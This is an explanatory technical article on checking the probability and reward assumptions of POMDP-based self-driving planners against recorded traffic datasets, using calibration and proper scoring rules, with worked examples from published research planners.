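# Validating the transition and reward models of probabilistic planners for self-driving cars

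## What does a probabilistic driving planner assume about traffic?

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides, several times a second, whether to hold its lane, move over, slow down or go. Perception software gives it the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and control software turns its decisions into steering and braking. Some planners follow hand-written rules, and some imitate recorded human driving. A probabilistic planner simulates what the surrounding traffic might do next, gives each possibility a probability and each outcome a value, and typically picks the manoeuvre with the highest average value.

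Probabilistic driving planners usually represent driving as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under chance. The planner's designers have to supply the probabilities and the values. Validating the planner largely means checking whether those numbers fit real traffic and human priorities. The planner's own calculations can't show this, because the search runs just as well on wrong numbers. Most published work concerns research planners, usually in simulation.

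### One lane change, piece by piece

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a demanding lane-change problem on a motorway. The ego vehicle, the self-driving car whose planner is under study, must cross from the rightmost to the leftmost of four lanes within 1,000 metres.

The *state*, s, contains everything about the scene that affects what happens next. Here, it consists of the position and velocity of every car and the hidden characteristics of each human driver, such as desired speed, following gap and willingness to yield. These characteristics make up the driver type. To save computing time, the simulation covers only the road within 50 metres ahead of or behind the ego vehicle, so a car closing at 10 metres per second reaches the ego vehicle five seconds after entering the simulated area.

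An *action*, a, is something the car can do in one 0.75-second step. The car can speed up, slow down or hold its speed while moving left, moving right or going straight, and it has a separate braking action.

The *transition model*, T(s' | s, a), gives the probability that the traffic scene changes from state s to state s' when the car takes action a. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. If a driver's behaviour ten seconds ago affects what happens next, the state must include information about it.

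The *reward function*, R(s, a, s'), scores each step. Sunberg and Kochenderfer give one point for reaching the left lane in time. They subtract a penalty, λ, for each step in which a car brakes harder than 4 m/s², and another λ for each step in which a car drops below 15 m/s. They tried values of λ from 0.5 to 8 because the mathematics doesn't determine how many steps of hard braking a completed lane change is worth. Engineers often write the reward function as a cost function, with the sign reversed.

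A *discount factor*, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025), a research planner for streets with crossing pedestrians, uses a γ of 0.98 per step, so a reward 34 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

A plain MDP assumes that the car knows the state. On a real road, the car can measure another car's speed but not its driver's intentions. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for this by adding an *observation model*, Z(o | s, a, s'), which is the probability that the sensors report o after action a, when the scene has changed from s to s'. It also replaces the known state with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the parts of the state that the car cannot see.

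The planner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after every observation. Sunberg and Kochenderfer do this with a particle filter. For each nearby car, the filter holds up to 5,000 guesses at the driver type, simulates one step ahead under each guess, and compares the result with what the car did. A guess gains weight if its predicted speed matches the observed speed. If it put the car in the wrong lane, it gets a twentieth of the weight it would otherwise have had. After a driver has followed closely for a few seconds, most of the weight is on impatient driver types.

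A *policy*, π, assigns an action to every belief. The best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

V(b) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Nobody expects an efficient exact method for large problems of this kind, so planners approximate by tree search. Each run of the search starts from the current belief and draws a driver type for each nearby car. It then tries an action, draws the next scene from the transition model, and repeats. In this simulation, a run lasts up to 40 steps, or 30 seconds of traffic. The search adds up the rewards and credits them to the actions that led to them. Later runs favour actions with good average rewards so far but still try less explored ones. After 1,000 runs, the car takes the best first action, observes the road again, updates its belief and starts a new search.

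### Where the probabilities come from

Many planners get their transition model from equations that traffic researchers wrote to describe ordinary driving. The commonest for speed is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a driver's acceleration from the speed v, the gap g to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (g* / g)² ]

g* = g₀ + τv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

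Here a is the driver's maximum acceleration (not the planner's action), v₀ is the desired speed and g* is the desired gap. The desired gap combines a standstill distance g₀, a time gap τ and a term that grows when the driver is catching up with the car ahead; b is the driver's comfortable deceleration. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration fades as the driver nears v₀. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car settles at its desired speed. When the actual gap shrinks below the desired gap, that term grows with the square of the ratio of desired to actual gap, and the driver brakes.

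A companion rule called MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane change", determines when a driver changes lanes. It first rules out any change that would force the car behind in the new lane to brake harder than a safe limit. It then adds up the changes in acceleration for that car and the car behind in the old lane, multiplies the sum by a politeness factor between 0 and 1, and adds the driver's own gain in acceleration. If the total exceeds a small threshold, the driver changes lanes.

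Sunberg and Kochenderfer used these values, most of them from earlier traffic research:

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Time gap τ (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill distance g₀ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| MOBIL politeness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
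| MOBIL safe braking limit (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| MOBIL threshold (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

At 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a car going equally fast, the timid driver wants 54 metres of space and the aggressive one 25.

Both rules are deterministic, so the probabilities come from a little noise on the acceleration and, mainly, from the assumed mix of drivers. Sunberg and Kochenderfer spread each parameter evenly between the timid and aggressive values, which is a modelling choice rather than a measurement of real drivers. They also varied how strongly the traits were correlated. When drivers who followed closely were also fast and impolite, even a planner that tracked only the average driver type performed nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge. When the traits were independent, the full POMDP search had a clear advantage. The benefit of the more elaborate planner therefore depends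 on how correlated these traits are among real drivers, which can only be learned from traffic data.

A larger assumption is that other drivers never crash. The IDM and MOBIL driver models don't produce collisions, and the simulation scales down the noise whenever it might cause one. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say they found no suitable model of how human drivers interact in the moments before a crash, so they counted hard braking and very slow driving as signs of danger. That is a reasonable way to compare planners, but the chance of another driver failing to brake is zero in this model, however aggressive the driver.

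City driving needs more kinds of behaviour. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each nearby driver follows one of a few models (keep to the lane, change left, change right), each with a style parameter. The planner infers both the model and the style from noisy position measurements. It also assumes that each driver's intention is fixed and independent of everyone else's, so it doesn't account for a driver who starts to pull out and then decides not to. HyPlan uses an even simpler transition model, in which other road users head for their goals in a straight line.

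The other main source of probabilities is a neural network trained on recordings to predict where road users will go. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses one called QCNet, which proposes several possible future paths for each road user, with probabilities. The planner samples complete versions of the next eight seconds from these paths, 64 at a time in the published tests. It then searches over nine manoeuvres for the ego vehicle, which combine three paths with shifts of up to a metre to either side. The whole search takes about 14 milliseconds on a server processor. The planner still uses IDM and MOBIL, but only to control the ego vehicle.

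A learned predictor can pick up driving habits that hand-written equations leave out, but it has no time gap or politeness factor for an engineer to inspect. Vec-QMDP also fixes each sampled path before the search begins, so the other cars don't react to the ego vehicle. Unlike an IDM driver, which brakes when someone cuts in, a car in Vec-QMDP's search yields only if its sampled path already has it slowing down.

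### A gap in the traffic

A small example makes the stakes easier to see. The ego vehicle waits to enter a gap ahead of an approaching car. Entering now instead of after that car has passed saves 5 seconds, and the reward function values each second at 1. The approaching driver will probably slow down to make room. With probability q the driver doesn't, and in 10% of those cases the cars collide, at a cost of 10,000. Waiting is worth 0. Going is worth

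5 − q × 0.1 × 10,000 = 5 − 1,000q

The planner therefore goes whenever q is below 0.005, or one driver in 200.

How accurate a planner's model must be depends on the decision. Suppose the transition model sets q, the probability that a driver fails to slow, at 0.004. Going then appears to be worth +1, so the car enters the gap. If 2% of drivers actually fail to slow, going is worth 5 − 20 = −15. The model is off by less than two percentage points, but the planner makes the wrong choice every time this situation comes up. If the model instead put q at 0.001 when the true value was 0.004, it would be off by a factor of four, but the planner would still choose correctly because both values are below the break-even point.

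The yielding driver is also central to one of the best-known designs in this field. *MPDM* (multipolicy decision-making), by Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues, describes a car stuck behind slow traffic that has to pull out in front of a faster vehicle to get past. In their simulation, the faster vehicle slows down. If it were assumed to hold its speed, the planner would rule out the lane change. The assumption is useful because a planner that never counts on other drivers' cooperation can wait a very long time at a busy merge. But the method simulates only each driver's most likely behaviour, which in the gap example amounts to setting q to zero. Cunningham and colleagues leave the exceptions to the car's individual driving behaviours, each of which must always have a safe action available.

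### Wrong numbers and weak searches

The error in the example was in the transition model, but an error in the observation model can cause a similar mistake even when q is right. Suppose 2% of drivers won't yield and the planner uses the correct rate. Its speed tracker reports "slowing" for 90% of the drivers who will yield and, according to the observation model, for 10% of those who won't. After such a report, the planner's belief that this driver won't yield falls to about 0.0023, and the car goes. If distant speed measurements are noisier than the engineers thought, and the tracker actually reports "slowing" for 40% of the non-yielding drivers, the correct probability is about 0.009, which is high enough that the car should have waited.

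The planner's decision also depends on the reward function. Raising the collision penalty from 10,000 to 50,000 lowers the break-even q from 0.005 to 0.001, so the planner waits even with its mistaken q of 0.004. A heavier penalty can therefore hide a wrong probability that a lighter one can expose. The manoeuvre alone isn't enough to identify which number was wrong, because q, the 10% and the 10,000 affect the decision only through their product. Checking the reward values requires human judgement about how much a collision or a lost second should count.

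The search procedure, or solver, can fail even when every number is correct. If q has its true value of 0.02, entering the gap leads to a collision once in 500 times. When a simple search draws 64 random futures, the number of traffic samples in the Vec-QMDP tests, about 88% of such searches contain no collision, and the car enters the gap. With 1,000 futures, that share falls to about 14%. More computation helps, and so does importance sampling, which draws dangerous futures more often than they occur and gives them less weight to compensate. BoT-Drive and Vec-QMDP both use importance sampling, but they use it to refine the car's exact path after the tree search has chosen the manoeuvre.

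Shortcuts in the search cause another kind of solver error. Vec-QMDP uses QMDP, a standard approximation that treats all uncertainty as gone after the first action. The planner therefore assigns no value to edging towards the lane line just to see whether the other driver makes room, because it assumes the answer will be known after any first action. Jin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of Vec-QMDP.

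More computation cannot correct a wrong q. If the model sets q to 0.004, even a perfect solver enters the gap every time. Engineers call this problem model misspecification, meaning that the planner's model differs from real traffic. They can check the solver by running the planner in a simulator built from its own model and comparing it with an ideal planner that knows the hidden state. To check the model, they need evidence from outside it, which can be recordings of traffic or people's judgements of the outcomes.

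Sunberg and Kochenderfer report that their POMDP planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations, or raised the success rate by half, compared with simpler MDP planners. Each point on their performance curves comes from 5,000 simulated runs, so this is good evidence that reasoning about hidden driver types helps if drivers behave like IDM and MOBIL drivers. They also tested the planner on drivers whose parameters differed from the ones it was built for, but those drivers still followed IDM and MOBIL. The BoT-Drive and Vec-QMDP teams tested on the nuPlan benchmark, which is closer to real traffic because it starts from recorded city scenes. But a good driving score there depends on the predictor, the reward function and the search together, so it doesn't show whether q was right.

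### Which cars use such planners

The clearest case on public roads is May Mobility, an American company that runs autonomous minivans. Its chief executive and co-founder, Edwin Olson, co-wrote the original MPDM paper, and the company describes the method as its own patented technology in *Building an AV the May Way*. A reporter for Tech Brew (2025) rode in one of its Toyota Siennas in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with no safety driver on board. When a garbage truck blocked the van's way in a parking lot, the van waited for the truck to finish, where a human might have driven around it. Olson said "it did a safe thing".

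May Mobility's account of its software in *Autonomy at Scale* (2023) differs from the original academic paper in ways that matter for validation. In the company's account, the system considers 6 to 12 policies (such as following the lane, braking for a pedestrian or shifting slightly left) and simulates hundreds of futures, five times a second. These futures include unlikely behaviour by other road users, whereas the planner in the original paper simulated only the most likely behaviour. The system then rejects any policy that leads to a collision or close call in any plausible future, and chooses the remaining policy that makes the most comfortable progress.

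On that description, the van waits if the simulator produces a future in which the approaching driver fails to slow and the cars collide, whether q is 0.02 or 0.0002, and goes if the simulator never produces that future. It does not weigh 5 seconds against 1,000q. A validator therefore needs to check whether the set of simulated behaviours is complete and where the boundary of "plausible" lies, rather than whether the probability is right. May Mobility describes plausible actions as physically possible and consistent with the last few seconds of movement. The white paper gives no figures for that boundary. It also does not set out the underlying models of human behaviour, which the company lists as one of the two hard problems it had to solve.

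The evidence for other manufacturers is limited to research. In August 2025, Nissan was granted a US patent on a method that combines a POMDP model with demonstrations of driving by a user (Nissan, 2025), but the patent does not show that any car on the road uses the method. *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Hubmann, 2021) presents a POMDP planner for junctions and for lane changes into narrow gaps, which Hubmann developed while working with BMW and evaluated in simulation. Engineers from SenseTime co-wrote the BoT-Drive paper and engineers from Li Auto co-wrote the Vec-QMDP paper, but neither paper reports what runs in the companies' vehicles.

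Universities have also put such planners in real cars. The MPDM team used one to try passing manoeuvres, and Ulbrich and Maurer's *Probabilistic Online POMDP Decision Making for Lane Changes in Fully Automated Driving* describes a POMDP for lane changes in "Leonie", a research car built to drive itself around the inner ring road of Braunschweig, Germany.

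## Which records of real traffic can the models be checked against?

To check a transition model, an engineer needs the positions of real road users, recorded many times a second, along with the lanes and signals around them. The most useful records are *naturalistic driving data*, which researchers collect from ordinary traffic without instructing the drivers. These records come from drones, private cars carrying sensors, roadside equipment, and the logs of self-driving fleets.

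### From the air, the roadside and the car

Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, filmed German motorways from a drone hovering beside the road. From above, no vehicle hides another, and drivers rarely notice the camera. The mean position error, measured against hand-drawn labels, was below 3 centimetres in each direction. But the camera covers only about 420 metres of road, which a typical vehicle crosses in under 14 seconds. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's lane-change planner looks 30 seconds ahead, so highD can check only the first part of such a forecast.

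In *The inD Dataset*, Bock, Krajewski and colleagues (2019) used the same method at four city junctions without traffic lights. Nearly half of the road users they recorded were pedestrians or cyclists.

The largest record from private cars is SHRP 2, named after the second Strategic Highway Research Program in the United States. More than 3,500 volunteers drove with cameras, radar and GPS on board, and the equipment recorded every trip from ignition on to ignition off (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024, *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*). The data show how one person drives over months, but they show much less of the surrounding traffic because the radar faces forward. They are not freely available.

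Roadside sensors can record one place for much longer than a battery-powered drone can. The best-known example is NGSIM, for which the US Department of Transportation mounted cameras on tall buildings beside two Californian motorways. The original vehicle tracks contain collisions that never happened and physically impossible accelerations, many of them where one camera's view meets the next. Krajewski and colleagues advise against using these tracks uncorrected, and also warn that drivers may mistake roadside sensors for speed cameras.

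Self-driving fleets supply the largest collections of detailed tracks of surrounding traffic. For the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, searched a much larger archive for interactions such as merges, unprotected turns and close passes. Software then processed the recordings offline, using both earlier and later frames to locate each road user. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, scored their fleet's logs for "interestingness" and kept the high-scoring ones. They acknowledge that the tracking is imperfect, and their forecasting files omit vehicle sizes, so an engineer has to assume a car's length before calculating a gap.

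| Record | Where and when | Size | Samples per second | Length of view | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | Six motorway sites near Cologne, 2017–18 | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles | 25 | Median 13.6 seconds per vehicle | Night, rain, wind, most slow traffic |
| inD | Four junctions in Aachen, 2017–19 | 10 hours, over 11,500 road users | 25 | One passage through the junction | Traffic lights, poor light, strong wind |
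| SHRP 2 | Six US sites, 2010–13 | About 34 million miles | Varies by sensor | Whole trips | Most traffic beside and behind the car |
| NGSIM motorways | Two sites in California, 2005–06 | 1.5 hours, 9,206 vehicles | 10 | 500–640 metres of road | Fast traffic, most trucks |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities, before 2021 | 574 hours, about 104,000 clips | 10 | Up to 20 seconds | Uneventful driving, anything hidden from the car |
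| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | 763 hours, 250,000 clips | 10 | Up to 11 seconds | Uneventful driving, vehicle sizes |

### Waymo's data against Phoenix traffic

In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption among researchers that the Waymo tracks accurately show how traffic moves. They used their own record, made in January 2023 by a helicopter with an 8K camera that followed driverless taxis around Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona. All the taxis belonged to one operator, and the other vehicles had human drivers.

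The team first measured the error in its own tracks. It picked 40 landmarks along a 2.2-kilometre stretch of road, used the raw video to note when vehicles passed them, and compared 60 of the resulting distances with those from its tracking software. The error along the road averaged 0.28 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres, and the standard deviation across the road was 0.53 metres. No such error figures exist for the Waymo tracks.

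The first behaviour was setting off at a green light. The researchers timed the headway, the interval between one queued vehicle and the next crossing a line. In Phoenix, taxis behind a human driver left headways of about 2 seconds, shorter than any in the Waymo sample. The difference is statistically significant, but the Phoenix sample had only seven of these headways. For human drivers behind other human drivers, the researchers found no significant difference between 110 headways from Phoenix and 1,788 from Waymo (p = 0.125).

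In the Waymo data, the second car in the queue took 2.89 seconds to follow the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in an older traffic-camera study of three US intersections. Waymo's average was longer at all five queue positions. The camera study dates from 2005, so changes in drivers or differences between junctions could account for some of the difference.

For the second behaviour, braking to a stop behind another vehicle, the team had 38 stops from Phoenix and 775 from Waymo. It built a small transition model from the Waymo stops by sorting the gap, the relative speed and the following car's speed into 4,096 bins and counting the moves between bins every tenth of a second. The model gave the Phoenix transitions a mean probability of 0.63, against 0.75 for Waymo's. In five of the 38 Phoenix stops, the geometric mean of the probability per step was below 0.3. Some of the difference between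 the two means comes from the method. The team scored the Waymo stops with a model built from those same stops, and it spread each Phoenix observation over several bins to allow for measurement error, which tends to lower the Phoenix score.

A second comparison of the stops removes the effect of the error by *simulation-extrapolation* (SIMEX). The researchers calculated the distance between a Phoenix stop and a Waymo stop. They then added artificial error to the Phoenix track, with the same variance as the measured error, and calculated the distance again. They repeated this with twice the variance. A quadratic curve through the three distances, T(0), T(1) and T(2), leads back to the distance they would expect with no error at all:

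T(−1) = 3T(0) − 3T(1) + T(2)

If the three distances were 1.00, 1.10 and 1.18, for instance, the corrected distance would be 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues measured distance by *dynamic time warping* (DTW). Two drivers may brake in the same way but half a second apart, and a comparison at each instant would count the delay as a difference in braking. DTW stretches parts of each sequence, without reversing time, until the two match as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. The researchers scaled gap, relative speed and speed by their spreads, applied DTW to all three together, and divided the total by the length of the match. DTW is designed to ignore a constant delay, so it can't show whether one group of drivers reacts later than another.

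After correction, the average distance between a Phoenix stop and a Waymo stop was 0.22 greater than the average between two Waymo stops. The team shuffled the labels on these distances 5,000 times and never got a difference that large. For lane changes, the third behaviour, the difference was similar, at 0.18 (p = 0.0086), based on 13 lane changes from Phoenix and 200 from Waymo. These p-values overstate the evidence because the shuffling treats the distances as independent. The 38 Phoenix stops yield 29,450 Phoenix–Waymo distances, and each Phoenix stop appears in 775 of them.

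Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo data contain too few short headways and sharp decelerations, and that models calibrated on them alone may understate the variability and risk of real driving. They don't claim to know the cause. The Waymo clips predate 2021 and come from six cities, the taxis' software had changed by 2023, and the two teams used different sensors and smoothing. The stopping and lane-change tests compared self-driving cars with other self-driving cars, but a planner's transition model mostly has to predict people. The study's only comparisons of human drivers are of queues, and their results conflict.

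### How a recording distorts behaviour

Smoothing is one possible cause of the discrepancy in the Phoenix comparison, but every dataset of this kind needs it. Drone video records positions, so acceleration has to be calculated from the differences between them, which magnifies every error. If each position in a 25-frame-per-second video has a random error of 3 centimetres, the unsmoothed acceleration is off by about 46 m/s², several times what a road car can reach under braking.

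But smoothing also flattens real events. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025), a field study of a driver-assistance system, averages GPS tracks over one second. Half a second of braking at 7 m/s² then appears as 3.5 m/s², below the 4 m/s² that Sunberg and Kochenderfer count as hard braking. A driver model fitted to data smoothed this way will brake too gently.

Researchers usually check a dataset by counting implausible values. The Tesla study flags accelerations outside −8 to 5 m/s², and *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) applies the same kind of check to Waymo tracks. This detects noise but not tracks that are too smooth, because gentle braking is always plausible.

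Tracking noise can produce a long tail of high accelerations as easily as hard braking does, and it takes an independent measurement to tell the two apart. *trajdata* (2023), a tool that puts many datasets into one format, shows such a tail in the Waymo data and tightly clustered, gentle values in INTERACTION, a drone dataset. That seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the Waymo tail could be tracking noise.

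Selecting clips distorts the probabilities of what drivers do, though it does little harm if the selection depends only on how a scene begins. A team that keeps every clip in which a car approaches a merging vehicle, whatever the driver does next, still gets the true share of drivers who slow down. But Waymo's engineers searched for clips by what happened during them, with queries such as "agent A changed lanes at time t", and placed the interaction near the middle of each clip.

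In the gap example from the previous section, the planner should go if fewer than one driver in 200 fails to slow. Suppose the true figure is one in 1,000, but a search keeps all of those cases and only a tenth of the ordinary ones. About 1% of drivers in the resulting dataset then fail to slow, and a planner that uses this figure waits when it should go. A search for completed merges could make the figure too low by leaving out the drivers who closed the gap. An engineer who knows the sampling rates can remove the bias by weighting the clips.

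A different problem with ordinary scenes is that many road users don't move. *trajdata* reports that 53.6% of those in the Waymo data are stationary, so a model's average score over all tracks depends largely on predicting that parked cars will stay parked.

Crashes are scarce in all of these records except SHRP 2. In SHRP 2, an algorithm flagged harsh braking, swerves and similar signs, and analysts then confirmed about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes on video. Ali and colleagues estimate 47 crashes per million miles, over ten times the national rate at which vehicles appear in police-reported crashes, so most were probably minor. Even at that rate, the 45,000 kilometres of driving in highD would contain about one crash. Fitting a model to highD therefore reveals almost nothing about the last seconds before a collision.

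### Traffic around a self-driving car

Every track in the Waymo and Argoverse data comes from within sensor range of a self-driving car. Krajewski and colleagues argue for using drones partly because people may drive differently near a car with conspicuous sensors, but they did not measure this effect. A planner's model should include any such effect, since the planner's own vehicle may look just as conspicuous, and drone footage of purely human traffic can't show it.

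The effect may also be indirect. In the driving-simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people kept longer margins as the share of automated trucks rose, but only because they were more often behind a truck. If a model used a single time gap fitted to all drivers, this change in the vehicles ahead would look like a change in the drivers. Earlier studies on real roads found that people followed vans and light trucks more closely than cars, so the simulator result needs confirmation in real traffic.

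### From one city to another

Wilson and colleagues note that Miami has 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds as wintertime Detroit. A transition model fitted in Detroit would be based on little evidence about how these vehicles move.

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) trained three neural-network predictors on one dataset and tested them on others, using the fleet datasets Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes, and found that accuracy dropped markedly. Such tests can't isolate the effect of place, because the sensors change along with the city. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024) makes this point about moving a predictor between drone and fleet data. In that paper, accuracy fell more when the predictor was trained on the drone data, which cover a narrower range of traffic.

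Removing one city from a single dataset gives a cleaner test. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), researchers removed every Pittsburgh scene from the training data of two end-to-end driving models, neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a path. On Pittsburgh roads, the models trained with the city's scenes averaged about 11 points higher on a 100-point driving scale than those trained without them. In the other cities, the difference was under one point.

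Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with how the streets look, which wouldn't help a planner that works from positions and lanes. But a third network, with no sensor input, also gained 3.3 points, which suggests that patterns of movement differ between cities too.

### A fair test set

Many standard benchmarks hide this problem. Wilson and colleagues divided their clips at random, so the same six cities appear in the training and test data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) divided recorded Singapore scenes at random into two groups so alike that an attempt to tell them apart did no better than guessing.

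A fair test uses data from roads and dates that were not used to fit the model. With highD, an engineer could fit the IDM parameters on five sites and test them on the sixth. Each recording should be used only for fitting or only for testing, because vehicles in the same queue are not independent.

*CityGen* (2026) proposes a harder test with nuScenes, training on data from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and testing on data from Boston. The Shifts dataset, which *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses, covers six places in Russia, Israel and the United States over three seasons and was designed to test predictors under such changes. Testing on traffic from a later period requires new recordings. Waymo has added maps and sensor data to its motion dataset since 2021 but no new driving, so the dataset can't be used to check whether traffic has changed since then.

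The measurement error in the test data must also be known, and it must be small enough to answer the question being tested. In the Phoenix tracks, the gap between two vehicles has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's normal driver stops 2 metres behind the car in front and their aggressive driver stops at 0 metres, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a single measured gap. Averaging over many stops could distinguish them if the measured gaps aren't systematically too large or too small.

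Finally, the recordings have to cover the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to work. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) uses scenarios from highD to test automated lane-keeping systems, which the relevant regulation limited to 60 km/h. Most highD traffic moves faster, and the paper concludes that recordings of slower traffic would suit the purpose better. The Waymo data cover plenty of junctions, but Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis in which 71.7% of the traffic-signal states were unknown or missing. Such data need repair before they can be used to model how drivers respond to a changing light.

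Combining datasets widens the coverage. Feng and colleagues assembled 1,337 hours of data from 15 cities, and training on the larger collection improved their predictors. They first had to reconcile differences in clip length, map resolution and vehicle descriptions. Pooling also doesn't remove the measurement errors in each source.

The number of hours and cities recorded is still a crude measure of coverage. *ModeSeq* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that a recording shows only one of the futures that could have followed from a scene. If a model predicts a 2% chance that a driver won't slow down, one driver who slows neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. To check that probability, the test set needs many comparable approaches to the same kind of gap, in each condition where the planner will rely on it.

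## Do the predicted probabilities match what other road users do?

An engineer can check a model's probabilities against recorded traffic that wasn't used to build the model. At many points in the recording, the engineer gives the model only the information available to a car by then, and compares its forecast with what the road users did next. This is an open-loop test, which means the recording is fixed and the planner's actions can't change what others do. The test therefore can't show how a driver would have responded to a manoeuvre that nobody made.

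Some checks of this kind score each forecast and average the scores, while others group similar forecasts and count how often the event happened.

### Scores that favour honest forecasts

The most direct score is the *held-out likelihood*, the probability that the model gave to what actually happened in the unused recordings. Multiplying thousands of these probabilities gives a tiny number, so engineers average their logarithms instead. The negative of this average is the *logarithmic score*, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts a 2% chance that a driver won't slow. The forecast scores −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, if the driver slows, and −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, if the driver doesn't.

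The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.98 that a driver will slow scores 0.0004 if the driver slows and 0.96 if the driver doesn't.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If the event really happens with probability θ, the expected Brier score is

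θ(1 − p)² + (1 − θ)p² = θ(1 − θ) + (p − θ)²

The first term on the right depends only on the traffic. The second is the price of a wrong forecast, and it vanishes only when p = θ. The expected logarithmic score also splits into a part that depends on the traffic and a penalty for error:

θ ln(θ/p) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − p)]

Other plausible scores lack this property. Suppose an engineer scored forecasts by the absolute difference between p and the outcome, and a dangerous event happened 2% of the time. A forecast of 2% would receive an average penalty of 0.039, but a forecast of zero would receive only 0.020, so the score would favour a model that gave the event no chance of happening.

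Of the two proper scores, the logarithmic score penalizes underestimating a rare event more heavily. In the gap example, where the car waits to enter a gap ahead of an approaching driver, the model's probability that the driver would not slow was 0.4%, but the true probability was 2%. That error worsens the expected Brier score by about 1% and the expected logarithmic score by about 17%. The logarithmic score also becomes infinite if an event occurs that had zero probability in the model, such as a recorded crash when the model assumes other drivers never crash.

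For a continuous quantity such as acceleration, the model gives a probability density, and the logarithmic score is applied in the same way. Suppose a model expects a driver to brake at 1 m/s², with a normal distribution around that value, and the driver brakes at 2 m/s². The forecast scores 2.2 if its standard deviation is 0.5 m/s² and 1.4 if it is 1 m/s², where lower is better. If the driver had braked at exactly 1 m/s², the narrower forecast would have scored better, at 0.2 against 0.9. These scores depend on the units, so they are useful only for comparing models on the same recordings.

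### Calibration, and 1,000 forecasts that matter

A proper score can show that one model beats another without showing whether either is *calibrated*. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, about 2% of the events to which it gives a probability of 2% happen. To check calibration, the engineer sorts the forecasts into bins by probability and plots each bin's average forecast against the share of cases in which the event happened. In this *reliability diagram*, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

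*On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025), a study of location data, points out that the diagram doesn't show how many forecasts each bin holds. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026), which describes a research planner, pairs the diagram with a histogram of those counts.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin b, which holds n_b of the N forecasts, it takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency, then weights the gap by the bin's size:

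ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | average forecast in b − observed frequency in b |

This weighting can hide the errors that matter most to a planner. Suppose a model makes 100,000 forecasts, and 1,000 of them give a 0.4% chance that a driver will not slow. An engineer would expect four of those drivers not to slow, but counts 20. If the forecasts were right, a count that high would occur about once in 100 million tests. The observed frequency is 2%, a gap of 0.016. But this bin holds only 1% of the forecasts, so it adds just 0.00016 to the ECE. If the other 99,000 forecasts are perfect, the model's total ECE is also 0.00016, which makes it look almost perfectly calibrated.

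The planner in the gap example goes whenever the probability is below 0.5%, so it would go in all 1,000 of these cases, and its predicted total value would be +1,000. If 20 drivers don't slow and a tenth of those cases end in a collision, there would be two collisions and a total value of −15,000.

Wide bins can hide even the 0.00016. With the usual ten equal bins, all forecasts below 10% share one bin. Suppose that bin also holds 9,000 forecasts that give a driver a 2% chance of not slowing. We would expect 180 of those drivers not to slow, but the actual number is 164. The two errors cancel exactly, because the bin as a whole predicts 184 such drivers and contains 184. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), a tutorial, lists another drawback: the common form of the ECE uses only the most probable outcome of each forecast. If a model predicts six possible paths for a driver, the probability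 of the least likely path is never checked.

Engineers therefore need to check calibration in the situations where the planner's decision depends on the predicted probability. In the gap example, they would collect forecasts for drivers approaching a merging car, taking those between, say, 0.1% and 2% and sorting them into narrow bins. They would then repeat the count for different speeds, gap lengths and weather. They can group forecasts only by information available to the car at the time of the forecast, because grouping by what happened later would distort the frequencies in the same way as selecting clips by their outcome.

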